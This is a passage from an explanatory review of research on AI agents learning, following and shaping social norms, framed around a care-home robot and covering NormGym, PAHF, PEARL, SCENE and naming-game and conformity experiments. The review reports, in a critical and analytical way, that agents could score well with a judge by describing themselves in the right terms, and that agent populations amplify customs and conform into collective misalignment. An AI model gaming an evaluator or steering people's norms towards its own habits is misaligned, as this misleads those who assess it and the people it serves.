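The accuracy figures also come from the 17 new norms, so the model did learn skills that applied beyond its training examples, but it couldn't combine them in the café. In 51 episodes, three for each norm, it succeeded 7 times (13.7%), compared with once for a model that practised only choosing moves. After training, the models' beliefs still hardly changed in response to what other agents did. A larger model might benefit more, but nobody has reported that experiment.

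### Meeting the same situation again

*NormGym* gives an agent one learning period, whereas a robot in a care home would meet similar situations every day and could keep notes on them. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) tested small open models this way, using real manners from China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia.

The learner tries to obtain something in conversation with a character from one of these cultures, played by a larger model. The character withholds it unless the learner shows the right manners, and is not allowed to explain what they are. After at most four turns, the larger model scores the conversation as 1 if the learner followed every relevant norm, 0 if it left something out, and −1 if it violated any norm. The average score is therefore the share of conversations that scored 1 minus the share that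 scored −1.

Each learner went through 50 situations per culture three times. Some learners wrote notes at every turn about what the character believed and wanted. Others looked at the score after each conversation and wrote down general norms for next time. The scores for learners with notes are averages over the second and third rounds.

| Model | No notes | Notes at each turn | Notes after each session |
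|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Gemma4-E2B | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Llama3-8B | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Llama3-3B | −0.18 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

Notes written after the session helped every model. Liu and colleagues suggest that updating notes at every turn amplifies passing noise. This is plausible because one odd remark from the character can change the notes. But notes written after the session and notes updated every turn also differ in what they contain and in how they use the score, so timing may not be the whole explanation.

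Part of the improvement came from repeated situations, because the learner always received its notes on the same situation first. Notes raised Gemma4-E4B's score by 0.21 in repeated situations and by 0.12 in new ones. The models may also have learned many of these manners during training, in which case the notes only prompted the models to apply them.

To check this, the researchers took 15 norms and reversed some of the behaviour they called for, so that one required respect for children instead of seniors. They also removed the character's name and nationality. Gemma4-E4B scored −0.42 without notes and −0.03 with them. It evidently learned something it could not have learned before the test, though violations were still slightly more common than full compliance. With only 15 situations, the upward trend from one round to the next was not statistically significant.

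A learner may write down the right norm and still not follow it. The two Gemma models wrote notes that resembled the true norms about equally well, but the larger model scored 0.34 and the smaller one 0.16. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models differ more in using norms than in inferring them. However, their measure of resemblance is rough, because it can reward a note for being on the right topic. In one Japanese scenario, the true norm was that the host gives a short speech before anyone discusses business, but the learner wrote only that guests should respect the host's pace. That learner may not have inferred the norm precisely enough to act on it. Telling a model the exact norm, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-5.6 Sol, more clearly separates failures to infer a norm from failures to use it.

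### Who goes first at a crossing

Some encounters last only seconds, such as when the robot and a resident with a walking frame reach the same doorway. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of encounter in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, using a game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car. Both are heading for the same crossing, and each player can change only their own speed. Players start with 50 points, lose some for the time they spend speeding up or slowing down, and gain 50 for getting across first. A collision leaves the pedestrian with −150 points and the car with −100.

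The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people and compared those that went well for the pair with those that went badly. They found three principles behind the good ones:

- *Outcome predictability* means that it becomes clear early who will go first. A network estimates the probability p of each outcome (pedestrian first, car first or collision), and the uncertainty is −Σ p log₂ p. This comes to 1.58 when all three are equally likely, and 0.57 when one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each.
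- *Value alignment* means that one player presses on while the other gives way. Each player gets an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic), and in good games the two angles add up to about 90°.
- *Advantage awareness* means that the player who starts closer or faster usually goes first, and that the car, which has less to lose, can be bolder.

The sum of the angles is not a sufficient guide, because two angles of 45° also add up to 90°, although neither player is giving way. The other two principles are needed to decide which of them goes.

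Yang and colleagues wrote the principles into a prompt for a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model was too slow to play in real time, so they trained a small, fast network to copy its decisions, and did the same for three other prompts. Twenty-four new people then played 72 games each against these networks without knowing that every opponent was a machine. When the prompt included the three principles, the agent and human together scored nearly four times as much as when it only described the game, and 43% more than two humans did on average. The humans' own scores were also highest with this agent.

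A much simpler prompt that told the model to fear collisions more than it wanted to win produced most of that improvement. The agent given the three principles did only 12% better than this cautious agent, so the cautious agent must also have done about 28% better than two humans. But in separate tests against recorded human play, the cautious prompt made models go first less often than people did, while models given the three principles generally didn't have this problem.

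The researchers found the principles themselves and put them in the agent's prompt, along with running measurements of the uncertainty and the angles, so the experiment does not show an agent picking up norms. It is closer to the condition in which GPT-5.6 Sol already knew the rule. When the agents played each other, networks trained directly on the human games did worse than the agent given the principles. A network trained only on the best games did worse still, probably because those games included no examples of players recovering from a bad start. The principles describe what earned points, and no player sanctioned another for ignoring them, so they may be closer to good tactics than to social norms.

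### Scripted partners and fixed rules

Only the crossing game tested the agent with real people, and each encounter lasted about six seconds. The other agents in *NormGym* are programs that never disagree about the rule or enforce it out of spite. In the cultural encounters, the same language model plays the offended host and decides whether the learner gave offence. Human evaluators accepted about 92% of its verdicts in a sample of 60 conversations, but an agent that satisfies a simulated host may still annoy a real one.

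Sanctions are also much clearer in the tests than in a living room, because every violation immediately puts a red cross above the agent responsible. The absence of a cross is therefore just as informative, which is why a single unpunished move could disprove GPT-5.6 Sol's false belief. If residents object to only one forbidden crossing in ten, a robot that starts with even odds on whether the rule exists would have to see 22 crossings pass without comment before the odds against it reached ten to one.

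None of these tests changes a norm partway through. *NormGym* does not penalize a model that learns the right rule within 50 steps and then stops learning, but in a home where the residents later changed the rule, that model would keep following the old one.

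## Keeping up when a norm changes

Ruth has taken her tea without milk every afternoon for months, but today she pushes the cup away. The care-home robot now has one new piece of evidence, which it could explain in at least five ways.

| What happened | Example | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden change | Her doctor has told her to give up caffeine | Drop the old preference at once |
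| Gradual change | She has been leaving a little more in the cup each week | Adjust its estimate a little at a time |
| Partial change | She now wants milk, but still wants tea at four o'clock | Revise one detail and keep the others |
| Context-dependent preference | She doesn't like tea when she has a cold | Keep the preference and add an exception |
| Noise | She was reaching for her newspaper | Change nothing |

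Only later evidence can distinguish these explanations. If Ruth has given up caffeine, she will refuse tomorrow's tea as well. If she was reaching for her newspaper, she will drink the tea. If the cold was the reason, she will refuse tea when she is ill and accept it when she is well, and a robot that mistakes this for a lasting change will revise its view each time she falls ill or recovers.

Measuring how much a preference has moved also helps. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) does this for a system that summarises product reviews. It represents a user's interests as weights that add up to one, and sums the sizes of all the changes in those weights from one interaction to the next. Suppose Ruth gives a weight of 0.8 to how hot her tea is and 0.2 to how soon it comes, and the two weights then swap. The total movement is 1.2, whether she changes her mind overnight or in twelve equal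 steps. If the weights later swap back, the total is 2.4, although she is back where she began. The total therefore measures how much change the robot has had to keep up with. To tell a sudden change from a gradual one, the robot also needs the size of the largest single step, which is 1.2 for the overnight change and 0.1 for the gradual one.

### How fast to forget

The simplest way to keep up with a changing norm is to give old evidence less weight. Policy shaping illustrates the benefits and drawbacks, because it rates an action only by D, the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals.

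Suppose a carer has approved ten times when the robot served the longest-standing residents first, and the residents then change the order. D starts at 10 and falls by one with each disapproval, so the robot is undecided after ten disapprovals and rates the old order as more likely wrong than right only after the eleventh. If labels are correct 80% of the time, the odds that the old order was right were about a million to one after the ten approvals. That confidence would be reasonable if the order could never change.

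The robot could instead multiply D by 0.8 before adding each new label:

D ← 0.8 D + 1 for an approval, or 0.8 D − 1 for a disapproval

Ten approvals now bring D to only 4.46. Three disapprovals then lower it to 2.57, 1.06 and −0.15, so the third one reverses the robot's estimate. But three mistaken disapprovals in a row would also reverse it, and when one label in five is wrong, the probability of three wrong labels in a row is 0.2³, or 0.008.

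| Discount per label | Disapprovals needed after ten approvals | Chance that this many labels in a row are all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1 in 49 million |
| 0.9 | 5 | 1 in 3,125 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1 in 125 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1 in 25 |

The real rate of false alarms is higher than the table's figure, because ten approvals in a row are unusual when a fifth of the labels are wrong. At that error rate, with a discount of 0.8, D would average about 3, and two wrong labels in a row would reduce it from 3 to 0.12. D can never rise above 5, so four disapprovals in a row are enough to overturn any history of approval, however long. This helps the agent adapt after a norm changes, but it wastes evidence when the norm is stable, since six months of agreement count for hardly more than two weeks of it.

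The designer also has to choose whether to discount old evidence with each new label or with each day. If everyone in the home respects a rule about the medicine cupboard, nobody may mention it for a month. Multiplying its weight by 0.8 each day would reduce the evidence for that rule to about a thousandth of its original weight. Discounting per label would preserve that evidence, but it would also preserve the evidence for a rule that the residents dropped three weeks ago without saying so.

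Some current systems don't discount old feedback at all. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that chooses between services, such as several ways to order a cappuccino. Its simpler version picks the service with the highest success rate so far. Suppose one café has pleased the user 40 times out of 50 and another 5 times out of 10. If the user stops liking the first café, the assistant will keep choosing it until it has failed 31 times in a row. The user can override the choice by naming a café, but only for that order. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant may never learn the user's true preferences if feedback is noisy or the preferences drift. They prove that it can still do better than a language model choosing without the counts, provided the remaining error is small enough.

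### Asking first and listening afterwards

A person who can talk doesn't have to disapprove three times, because one sentence can say what has changed. Researchers at Meta and Princeton built an agent around this. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, call the method PAHF, after the paper's title. (Kaiqu Liang also led the earlier work on hindsight simulation.) The agent keeps short written notes about each user and repeats three steps:

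1. It looks for notes that bear on the request. If the request is ambiguous and no note settles it, the agent asks the user and records the answer.
2. It acts on the request, the notes and any answer.
3. If the user corrects it, a language model decides whether the correction contains anything worth keeping, which a remark like "Thank you" does not. The agent then rewrites the most similar note, or adds a new one if no note is similar enough.

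In the paper's example, a user called Kate asks for a drink on three days. On the first day, the agent asks what she likes, and she says Coke. On the second, she is sleepy, the agent brings Coke, and she explains that she prefers tea when sleepy. On the third, the agent brings tea, but she now prefers coffee. The agent has no reason to ask on the second or third day because it already has a note that seems to answer the question. Only Kate's reaction can show that the note is too general or out of date.

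Liang and colleagues state this as a theorem. Suppose a user makes T requests, the user's preferences switch at most K times, and the agent always has a note that seems to settle what the user wants. The agent's expected errors grow in proportion to T if it gets no feedback after acting, but only in proportion to K if it gets feedback and updates its notes after the first error.

In the proof, an agent without later feedback sees exactly the same things whether Kate switched on day 10, on day 500 or never, so it has to behave the same way in all three cases. For some switching times, it will therefore be wrong on a fixed share of all requests. With feedback, the first wrong drink after each switch brings a correction, and the agent rewrites the note and makes no more mistakes until the next switch. Over 1,000 requests with four switches, it makes at most four errors. An agent without feedback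 would make 500 if its user switched for good halfway through.

The theorem assumes that the agent asks questions only when it is unsure. An agent that asked "Is Coke still your favourite?" before every fiftieth drink would make fewer than 50 errors after each switch even if nobody complained, though it would pester users whose tastes hadn't changed. The proof also assumes that the user corrects the first error, that the correction identifies the right action, and that one correction is enough. If Kate's tastes change for mornings, evenings and sleepy afternoons at once, the agent may have to make a separate error in each situation.

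Asking questions beforehand solves a different problem, the lack of a relevant note. If the agent asks k questions, each with m equally informative answers, its chance of error on an ambiguous request falls to about 1 in mᵏ. With 200 ambiguous requests, one question with four possible answers would leave about 50 errors, and two would leave 12 or 13.

To test the method, the researchers simulated 40 people asking a household or office robot to fetch and place things, and 20 people shopping online. The shoppers wanted products that met several requirements at once, and most of the options failed on just one. A language model played the people, except that a fixed program judged the purchases. The test had four phases:

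1. The agent starts with no notes and learns from feedback.
2. It handles new requests from the same people without any feedback.
3. Every person's preferences change, and the agent goes through the original learning tasks again with feedback.
4. It handles new requests under the changed preferences, again without feedback.

| Success rate (%) | Robot, before the change | Robot, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
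|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks beforehand only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Accepts correction only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Does both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After the change, the robot that only asked beforehand did worse than one with no memory. Its notes recorded what people used to want, so it didn't ask again. The robot with no memory improved from 32.3% to 44.8% without learning, so the new preferences were probably easier to guess.

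This failure did not recur in the shopping results, where the agent that only asked scored 56.0% after the change, twice the score of the agent without notes. This may be because products have many features, so the agent still had questions to ask, and the answers reflected what the shopper now wanted.

After a norm changed, most of the benefit came from accepting corrections. In the robot task, the difference between 68.3% and 68.8% is well within the margin of error. Asking beforehand mainly saved people from mistakes while the agent was still learning. The simulated users were unusually helpful because they explained what was wrong whenever the agent made a mistake, whereas someone like Ruth might just leave the tea to go cold without saying why.

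### Forgetting only what went wrong

PAHF can rewrite one note and leave the rest alone, but an agent that learns by changing its network's weights can't. If it discounts all its old evidence, it loses lessons that still hold along with outdated ones. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) gives the example of a user who cares about how long and how formal an answer is. If this user starts preferring long answers to short ones, the agent should become less sure about length, but it has no reason to relearn formality.

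PEARL chooses between several answers that language models have already written. It predicts how the user will rate each one and also tracks how uncertain each prediction is. It then picks the answer with the highest value of

predicted rating + 4 × ε × σ

Here σ is the uncertainty about that kind of answer, which shrinks as ratings come in. The other quantity, ε, is a running average of the agent's recent prediction errors for this user. After each rating, the new ε is 0.3 times the old one plus 0.7 times the latest error.

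In a simplified case, each kind of answer has its own uncertainty σ, equal to 1/√(1 + n) after n ratings. Suppose the user has rated 99 short answers and 10 long ones, so σ is 0.10 for short answers and 0.30 for long ones. The agent predicts a rating of 0.70 for a short answer and 0.50 for a long one, and ε is 0.10. The short answer scores 0.74 and the long one 0.62, so the agent gives the short answer. This time the user rates it only 0.20.

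The error of 0.50 raises ε from 0.10 to 0.38. The error also exceeds the running average, so PEARL restores uncertainty about short answers in proportion to the square of the error. With the published settings, σ for short answers rises to 0.11, which removes about as much confidence as 20 ratings had built. On the next request, the short answer scores 0.87 and the long one 0.96, so the agent tries a long answer. Its uncertainty about formality hasn't changed. If predictions improve, ε falls again and the agent goes back to choosing the answer it expects the user to like best.

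This is harder with real answers because they combine several attributes. If the disliked answer was both short and formal, PEARL becomes less sure about that combination. It needs ratings of answers that differ in only one respect to find out which attribute caused the dislike.

The researchers tested PEARL on PRISM, a collection in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. They trained the agent on some of the ratings and then reversed all the ratings of half the users, so that an answer with a score of 85 out of 100 now had a score of about 15. These are the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the agent had gone through the remaining data ten times:

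| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Never updates after the change | 0.541 |
| Chooses at random | 0.542 |
| Learns from a sliding window of recent interactions (best version) | 0.560 |
| Greedy: keeps learning, and always picks the highest predicted rating | 0.601 |
| PEARL without restored uncertainty | 0.616 |
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Best available answer every time | 0.875 |

PEARL beat greedy choice by 4.0 points, where a point is 0.01 on this scale. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy report that it beat methods that forget everything at the same rate by 3 to 10 points. The smallest lead was over a method that discounts old interactions so mildly that it hardly forgets anything, and the largest was over one that uses only the last 200 interactions. A method that periodically restarted came within 2 points of PEARL. When nobody's preferences changed, PEARL and greedy choice did about equally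 well.

The drift in this test was simulated and was a poor match for the problem that motivated PEARL, because reversing all of a person's ratings reverses their taste in everything, including accuracy. The change was partial only because half of the users kept their old ratings. A second, smaller simulation reversed all ratings for all users. Neither experiment changed a person's taste in length without also changing their taste in formality, so the main argument for selective forgetting still rests on the mathematics and the two-attribute example.

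The agent also benefited from seeing the same interactions ten times, but a real user who has changed their mind would not repeat the same conversations that often. After one pass through the data, PEARL trailed greedy choice by 1.3 points when a quarter of the users had changed, had no significant lead when half had, and led by 4.7 points when three quarters had.

### Replacing agents instead of teaching them

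A designer could also keep many different agents and let the ones that suit the current norms replace the others. Li, Sun and colleagues at Fudan University tried this with a method called EvolutionaryAgent, described in *Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms* (2024). They simulated a small society between 2000 and 2050, in which new norms replaced the old ones every ten years. Each agent was a language model given a written description of its personality, career and outlook on life.

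Every two simulated years, another language model scored how well each agent fitted the current norms. The agents with the highest scores survived into the next generation, and pairs of them produced new agents to replace those with the lowest scores. Each new agent inherited a mixture of its parents' descriptions, with some random changes. The agents' underlying language model stayed the same throughout.

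For comparison, the researchers tested ReAct and Reflexion, two kinds of agent that try to improve by reasoning about feedback. Both improved within each decade, but their performance fell when the norms changed. Reflexion had adapted better to the old norms than ReAct, but its performance still fell sharply because it kept acting on memories of them. The evolving population performed more steadily because it usually included some agents that already suited the new norms. Larger populations tended to do better.

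These scores are weak evidence about social norms. The judge was given the current norms, each agent's answers to a questionnaire about them, and a log of the agent's actions. An agent could therefore score higher by describing itself in the right terms. Scores also varied considerably with the language model used as the judge. GPT-4 was the strictest and came closest to human judges, but most of the experiments used the cheaper GPT-3.5.

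The norms were broad aims, such as making environmental sustainability a priority, and members of the simulated society didn't uphold them by reacting to violations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were artificial. Selection also has a practical drawback, because it can keep a population's average steady without any particular agent learning anything. A care home with one robot can't breed a better one every two years, and its residents would have to put up with a badly suited robot in the meantime.

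### From one person's preference to a group's norm

Kate is the authority on what she likes, so if she says she now prefers coffee, the agent is right to rewrite its note. PAHF also keeps each user's notes separate, which makes sense for drink preferences but leaves no obvious place to record a rule shared by everyone who uses the living room.

Suppose the residents begin to favour serving tea to whoever sits down first, changing their minds one at a time and without announcing it. At some point four of the ten expect the new order and six still expect the old one. Each afternoon one resident, picked at random, notices the order and complains if it is not the one they expect. A robot that rewrites its note after every complaint will change the order on 48% of afternoons. If the group stays divided like this for 50 afternoons, the robot will switch about 24 times, although the norm is changing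 only once. A robot that kept to the old order would receive about 20 complaints over the same period.

The theorem about PAHF limits errors to the number of switches because each correction reveals what the user now wants. It doesn't apply to the robot during a transition, when a correction reveals only what one resident wants. The robot can keep making errors for as long as the residents disagree.

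Discounting doesn't solve this either. If Bert still wants the old order and complains more than anyone else, three complaints from him in a row can switch the robot back to it even though everyone else has accepted the new one. The robot would do better to record who complained and when, and to count only each resident's latest opinion. Ten complaints from Bert would then count as one resident against the new order. PAHF's separate notes could supply this information if the agent learned to combine them.

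People follow a norm partly because they think others expect them to, so even a correct count of their opinions doesn't fully capture it. The old order could survive for some time after most residents had stopped wanting it, and a robot that followed their private opinions would switch too early.

The robot may also have little time to collect evidence. Wynn and colleagues point to experiments in which people's norms emerged and shifted within a single episode of repeated interaction. With a discount suited to rules that last for years, the robot would adapt far too slowly to such norms.

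### Rules that lapse in silence

New prohibitions are easier to discover than lapsed ones. If the residents decide that the robot may no longer park by the window, it will park there and someone may object. But if they stop caring whether anyone crosses in front of the television, the robot will keep taking its detour behind the armchairs. Nobody will correct it because the detour offends no one, so its tea deliveries will be slower than necessary, possibly for years.

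The robot can notice that a rule has lapsed only if it allows for that possibility in advance. Suppose it is certain today that the television rule holds, and assumes a 1% chance each day that the residents drop it. After 30 days with no evidence either way, it should be only 74% sure that the rule still holds. It then sees a resident walk across, and nobody objects. Suppose people cross on 5% of their walks through the room while the rule holds and on 50% once it has lapsed, and residents object to one in ten forbidden crossings. The robot should now be only about 20% sure that the rule still holds.

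Almost all of that drop comes from the crossing. The silence contributes very little, because residents mostly kept quiet even when they cared. A robot that learned only from reactions to its own behaviour would therefore miss the best evidence of a lapsed rule. This is worrying for current models, since those in Li and colleagues' *NormGym* learned mostly from their own violations and hardly at all from watching others. The robot should also consider who crossed, because a crossing by a visitor who never knew the rule is much weaker evidence than one by a resident who used to enforce it.

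### A correction from someone who hasn't changed

When Bert tells the robot off for serving in the new order, he may be reporting the group's norm or defending one that the others have abandoned. His words could be the same in both cases, so the robot can learn more from how the other residents react. If Ruth says, "We don't do that any more, Bert," the robot learns that the norm has changed and that she is willing to enforce the new one. If two others nod at Bert's complaint, the old norm probably still has support. If nobody says anything, the robot could ask whether the order has changed. PAHF asks when it has no note that settles the request, but a conflict between notes from different people would be an equally good reason to ask.

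The robot also has to notice that a reaction is a correction. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) tested this in simulated group chats, where six language models took turns as a newcomer who didn't know the group's norm. They counted how often the newcomer apologised, retracted or backed down in some other way within three turns of a sanction. Claude Opus 4.7 did so after 84.3% of sanctions and Mistral Medium 3.1 after 57.6%. Across the models, the rate was 80.4% when someone objected directly and 61.4% when someone mocked the newcomer by parodying its message. A change in norms would therefore be harder for these models to follow if the group teased people who kept to the old ways than if it told them openly. These rates can also overstate how well the models understood the correction, because a newcomer can apologise without having worked out what it did wrong.

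The direction of a change may matter too. Jacniacki and Bilski tested pairs of opposite norms, such as addressing people formally or informally. The models complied 99.3% of the time when the group was informal, but only 64.3% when it was formal. They also complied more often when the norm was to give full answers than when it was to give brief ones. These results come from separate groups with fixed norms, but they suggest that a model would follow a group towards its own default style more readily than away from it. A designer who tested only changes towards that default might overestimate how well the model adapts.

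### What a test of changing norms would need

Jacniacki and Bilski note that norms evolve as groups change, but their chats last at most eight turns each, and the hidden norm stays the same throughout, as it does in *NormGym*. PAHF and PEARL involve changes only in what individual users want, so their results can't show whether an agent would recognise that a norm has changed for half a group.

PAHF's four phases would be a reasonable basis for such a test. The agent would first learn a group's invented rule and apply it to new situations. The other members would then switch to a different rule one by one. They would enforce the old rule until they switched, and would let many violations pass without comment. Some groups should keep their rule but have a few mistaken or spiteful complaints, so that an agent couldn't succeed by assuming every complaint means a change. Others should drop a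 prohibition without replacing it. The members would have to switch on a schedule that didn't depend on what the agent did, because otherwise the agent might cause the change it was supposed to detect.

The test should report speed and false alarms separately, because an overall success rate would hide the trade-off between them. It could count how many interactions the agent takes to follow after most members switch, how often it reverses itself in between, and how often it abandons a rule that nobody has changed. The discounted tally with a factor of 0.8 would be a useful baseline because it needs no language model and its false-alarm rate is easy to estimate.

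## When agents help to shape the norms they learn

A researcher can make simulated group members change their habits on a fixed schedule, but real residents react to the robot. If it serves the longest-standing residents first every afternoon, some people who preferred the other order will get used to waiting. Others will stop complaining because complaining changes nothing. When the robot next checks what the residents want, it finds more support for the order it has been using.

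The loop has four steps:

1. The robot observes what the residents do and what they object to.
2. It adopts the custom that seems to have the most support.
3. The residents adjust to the robot by copying it, planning around it or giving up their objections.
4. The robot learns again from the residents' behaviour, and treats all of it as evidence of what they want.

*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of AI agents in which every member both gives and receives social information. Most methods for learning from people assume that one side teaches and the other learns, so a robot that uses them can't correct for its own influence on what it observes.

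### From 55% to 97%

A small calculation shows how far the loop can spread a custom. Suppose the population of a large retirement village is 80% human residents and 20% robots. They greet each other by either first name or surname, and 55% of the residents use first names. Each week, all the robots adopt the greeting that most residents use. Also each week, a quarter of the residents reconsider their greeting, and each copies the one used in a randomly chosen encounter.

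If p is the share of residents who use first names, and p is above one half, then a random encounter involves a first name with probability 0.8p + 0.2. The next week's share is therefore

0.75p + 0.25 (0.8p + 0.2) = 0.95p + 0.05

| Week | Residents who use first names |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 13 | 77% |
| 26 | 88% |
| 52 | 97% |

If the share had started at 45%, it would have fallen to 3% by the end of the year. Nobody argued for either greeting, and the residents had no tendency to join the majority. The share would have stayed at 55% on average without the robots, or with robots that used first names 55% of the time. All of the change comes from the robots always using the more common greeting, even when its share is only 55%. Training on comparisons pushes agents toward the same kind of exaggeration, as when it turned a 60% preference into a 98% habit.

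A robot that arrives at the end of the year will see almost everybody using first names and infer a strong norm. By then it may be right, because people could have begun to find surnames cold and to correct those who use them. In *The Emergence of Social Norms and Conventions*, Hawkins, Goodman and Goldstone point out that a convention can take on moral force.

### Tipping points among people

The calculation assumes that every resident is willing to switch. Enough people who refuse to switch can reverse a custom that everyone else follows. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how many it takes. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs were shown a picture of a face and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost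 money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own pair's choices, yet every group soon settled on one name.

The researchers then added confederates who always used the same new name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25% and 31%, most of the others adopted it, and in one comparison a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

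Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people use whichever name would have earned them the most in their recent encounters, about 12 of them in this experiment. If 15% of partners use the new name, the chance that someone met it in more than half of their last 12 encounters is less than 0.1%. At 25%, the chance is about 1.4%. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so a few early switches can lead to many more.

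Ten groups is a small sample, and Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal threshold. Participants had no attachment to the names and earned money only by matching. Residents who care about the serving order would probably be harder to sway.

A robot that never changes its behaviour resembles one of these confederates, and four identical robots in a home with 12 residents would make up 25% of the group. A designer might freeze the robots' learning to stop them from following the residents' habits, but the residents could still adapt to the robots.

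### Conventions among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the naming game with language models in place of people. In each interaction, two of 24 agents picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five interactions, but its instructions didn't mention a wider population. With three of the four models, groups settled on a shared letter within about 15 rounds, while groups of Llama 2 agents took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

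The groups favoured some letters over others, even when single agents did not. With only Q and M to choose from, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history picked M 50.8% of the time. This is indistinguishable from an even split, so testing such an agent alone would not have revealed the bias. By its third interaction, the agent picked M 56.3% of the time because of how agents responded to failure. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M in 84.8% of cases. An agent that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45.1%. Agents therefore matched on M more often, and they almost always repeated a choice that had just succeeded.

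Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2%, or one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on the weaker letter abandoned it even when no such agents were added. The 25% found in the human experiment therefore can't be used to predict how many agents it takes to overturn a convention in a group of models.

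Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have already learned this game from scientific papers in their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most models identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a success is to repeat it, but they were less reliable at predicting that the whole group would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that the simulation's own code narrows each agent's options after a match, which automatically makes later matches more likely.

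In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answer that this narrowing is a standard part of the naming game, and that the objection does not address the collective bias or the tipping points. Their point about the bias is a good one, because knowledge of coordination games might lead an agent to repeat a success but not to prefer M to Q. The objection still weakens the claim that models form conventions as people do. It matters less to someone who deploys the agents, since they converge even if they do so because of descriptions of convergence in their training data.

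Test results from a group of one size may not hold for a group of another. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction can magnify a model's biases, create new ones or overturn existing ones, and that these effects aren't proportional to the number of agents. According to *More different when AI agents work together, study suggests*, from City St George's, the group size at which the effects change depends on the model and the decision.

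### How strongly models follow a majority

The robots in the retirement village always joined the majority. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured how close real models come to that. The journal *Science Advances* published a version of the study in 2026, as AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* reports. The researchers gave each agent a list of the other agents' opinions on an arbitrary choice between two options, and asked it to pick one. If m is the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second, the probability of picking the first is close to

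P(m) = ½ [ tanh(βm) + 1 ]

β is the *majority force*. At β = 0 the agent chooses between the two options at random, and at very high values it always joins the majority. This curve fitted the behaviour of all ten models tested except GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The group's behaviour changes at β = 1. When 55% of a group supports the first option, m is 0.1. An agent with β = 1 then picks that option about 55% of the time, which leaves the split almost unchanged. An agent with β = 2 picks it 60% of the time. If everyone in the group chooses again each round with β = 2, support rises from 55% to 60%, 69%, 82%, 93% and 97%. If β is below 1, the split drifts back towards even.

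The majority force usually weakened as groups grew. Llama 3 70B could reach full agreement in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o up to about 80, and GPT-4 Turbo up to about 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, the roughly 150 to 200 relationships a person can maintain. The comparison is loose because no people took part in the task. All these models are several generations old.

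A model may have an opinion of its own as well as a tendency to conform. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added a bias h to the formula:

P(m) = ½ { tanh[β(m + h)] + 1 }

With h = 0.2, it takes a majority of 60 to 40 against the model's preferred option to cancel its bias. Suppose β is 2. A group that starts evenly divided will then settle on the preferred option, but if more than about 72% of its members start on the other side, the group stays there. A large enough bias prevents this trap. The limit is

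|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

which comes to 0.27 at β = 2. Any weaker bias can lose to an established majority.

The researchers fitted β and h for nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels. The share of pairs below the limit was over 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini model and 30% for a small GPT-5 model. To check the theory, they started groups with 95% of the agents on the side the model was biased against. The formula correctly predicted which groups would stay there and which would recover.

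They also added agents that never changed their answer, and later removed them. On one topic, the group kept its new position after the removal, although none of its remaining members remembered the added agents. On renewable energy, the group returned to its old position, even though the added agents had outnumbered the regular ones by more than four to one.

In these experiments, "misaligned" means contrary to what the same group would choose from an even start. That isn't always harmful, since one of the pairs was tea and coffee. The setting also favoured conformity, because the agents saw only a list of opinions and could reply only with an opinion. An agent with reasons or records to consult might resist conforming for longer.

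More recent models still conform, though not to everything. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested six of them with invented majorities. The models often switched to the majority's word when it was close in meaning to their own choice, but almost never when it was distant. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people heard others give an obviously wrong answer and went along with it in about 32% of the critical trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). The two results are hard to compare, because a model that switches between near-synonyms has given up much less than a person who denies what they can see.

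### Rules for a shared lake

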